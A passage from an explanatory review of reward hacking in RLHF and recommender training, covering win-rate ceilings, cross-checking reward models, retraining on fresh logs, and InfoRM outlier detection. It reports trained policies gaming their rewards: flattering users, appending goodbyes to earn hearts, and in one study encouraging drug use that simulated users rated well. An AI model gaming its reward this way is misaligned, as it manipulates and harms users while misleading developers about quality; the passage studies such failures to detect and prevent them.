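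Rewarding hearts only when a reply is also helpful should work better, judging by the maths experiments, but Han and colleagues didn't test it. A policy trained hard enough against both models may also learn to produce replies that both score too highly.

### The win-rate ceiling

The evidence for Meta's 65% ceiling was already thin, and the best-of-N arithmetic gives another reason to doubt it. Even picking the better of two drafts can exceed the ceiling, with a win rate of up to 67% by the reward model's own scores. Chai's best-of-4 could have reached 80%, and it improved retention.

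A high win rate is therefore not dangerous in itself, since choosing among ordinary replies can produce one. Meta also compares each version with its predecessor, which earlier reward models had already shaped, so the scores build on one another. The ceiling may work as a rule of thumb for Meta's cycle, but a company using another training method would have to find its own.

### A second opinion from other data

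A sudden gap between two win rates, like version 12's, is a more promising warning sign. A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert reproduces, offers some support for this. They split a set of preference comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

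Splitting the data catches errors that arise by chance in one half, but not a bias that both halves share. Two models trained on separate halves of Meta AI's hearts would both learn that goodbyes earn hearts, and two trained on thumbs ratings would both score flattery highly. To catch a shared bias, the second model needs a different kind of evidence, such as annotators' judgements or later retention.

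Some developers use several reward models during training itself, for example by taking the lowest score any of them gives. This seems to help somewhat, but it has the same weakness when all the models learn from the same comparisons.

### Fresh logs

Fresh data has the best evidence of any safeguard here. Retraining restored the accuracy of Meta's ageing reward models every time, and a live test favoured prompts from the latest version. The 2022 curve suggests why shorter cycles help. Suppose the company covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same in every stage, then

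quality = k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It equals 1.10βd with three stages, and a fourth adds only 0.29βd. This roughly agrees with Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where most methods gained little after the third round. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test of the same idea in OneRec, the system that chooses short videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app. Its developers trained one version on users' reactions to videos chosen by the old recommender, and another on a mix of about the same size that included reactions to OneRec's own choices. Compared with the previous system, comments fell by 5.0% with the old recommender's data and rose by 6.4% with the mix. Video views fell by 0.9% and rose by 0.7%, respectively.

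But fresh feedback doesn't help when users approve of replies that harm them. The simulated users rated the current policy's replies in every round, and the policy still learned to encourage drug use. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it doesn't capture this problem, because its labels were correct by definition.

### Removing stylistic giveaways

Targeted fixes often work once someone has noticed the problem. Besides cutting stock phrases, Nie and colleagues corrected a reward model that scored English replies higher even when the user wrote in Hindi. They collected extra comparisons and added training examples from live failures. On a set of hard cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. A penalty for very long replies, combined with other changes, cut endless repetition in live chats by 58%.

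These are large improvements, and each could be confirmed by counting. Hidden preferences are harder to address, and when one easy way to raise the score is blocked, training can find another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Training Meta AI to earn hearts didn't make its replies longer, but it did add goodbyes.

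### Looking for outliers during training

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a way to spot hacking without knowing in advance which habit to look for. Their reward model, InfoRM, has to squeeze each conversation and reply into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S is the list of numbers, Y is the human preference, and c sets how hard to squeeze. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping what predicts the preference, and the second penalises keeping anything else.

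The researchers then record where the starting policy's replies lie in this space. During training, they measure each new reply's distance from the centre of those original replies, giving more weight to directions in which the originals hardly varied. They count a reply as an outlier if fewer than 1% of ordinary replies should lie that far out, and they use the share of outliers as the warning signal.

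Suppose the list had just two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A reply 2 away from the average on the first number and average on the second has a squared distance of (2/1)² = 4. About 14% of ordinary replies lie at least that far out, so it passes. A reply only 0.8 away from the average on each number has a squared distance of 0.8² + (0.8/0.2)² = 16.6. Only about 2 in 10,000 ordinary replies lie that far out, so the method flags it.

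In tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, when the policy trained on a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and rose sharply later. GPT-4's ratings of the replies also fell in the later stages, and most replies that GPT-4 classified as hacked were outliers. Training on InfoRM's scores produced better chatbots. With Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained with InfoRM on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and the one trained with a standard reward model on 13.9%. Penalising outliers during training improved results further, mostly on harmful requests.

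This kind of alarm is the most useful for a company that doesn't know what its reward model has got wrong. However, GPT-4 was looking for familiar faults such as rambling and excessive caution, so the tests don't show that the method finds new ones. The reward models also learned from annotators' comparisons rather than user feedback. One trained on hearts would probably keep information about goodbyes, because goodbyes predict hearts. An ordinary goodbye wouldn't stand out, because the starting policy already wrote some, but a goodbye in reply to a greeting might. Nobody has tried the method on failures like those of Meta AI or GPT-4o.

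### Using feedback without a learned reward

OneRec's developers also tried leaving the reward model out of training. They gave a video a reward of +1 if the user's watch time ranked high among videos of similar length they had watched before, and −1 if the user pressed "dislike", and ignored everything else. Live tests compared this with a learned reward model and with a combination of the two. The table shows the changes on the main Kuaishou app, relative to the previous system.

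| Measure | Learned reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that direct feedback avoids reward hacking, but these results don't test that claim because the developers didn't measure hacking in either version. The learned model combined several goals, while the direct reward was mostly watching time, so each version improved what it was rewarded for. Direct feedback removes the reward model's prediction errors, but watching time is still a stand-in for what is good for the user, and a recommender can raise it with videos that people regret watching.

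The results are also hard to apply to chatbots. A recommender chooses from existing videos, many of which other people have already watched, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time. Direct feedback therefore covers only the reply the user saw, and the chatbot can't compare drafts without a model to score them. Judging each reaction against the same user's habits could transfer more easily. A chat company could check whether a user wrote more than they usually do in that type of conversation, which would remove some of the differences between conversations that reward models exploit.

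When OneRec-V2 handled all the requests in a test group on the main app, likes rose by 15% and comments by 29%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45%. That drop would not have shown up in engagement figures alone. The reward may not have caused it, because the new system differed from the old one in other ways too.

### User signals for selection and testing only

Nie and colleagues were the most cautious, using their user-signal models only to help choose training examples. The next three versions all did well, but the team had also adopted the win-rate ceiling and changed its annotation guidelines, and it never A/B tested the restricted use of the models on its own. A better argument for this restriction is that selecting examples mathematically limits how far a single round can move the replies, though not how far a series of versions can.

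Testing with user signals applies even less pressure. Choosing the best-liked of five finished chatbots moves the replies by at most 0.81 nats, compared with picking one of the five at random. This limit doesn't cover how far the five had already moved in training. A company that wants to use thumbs ratings as a test therefore has to keep them out of the reward, and it still needs another test for faults that users like. OpenAI didn't keep them out of the reward in April 2025.
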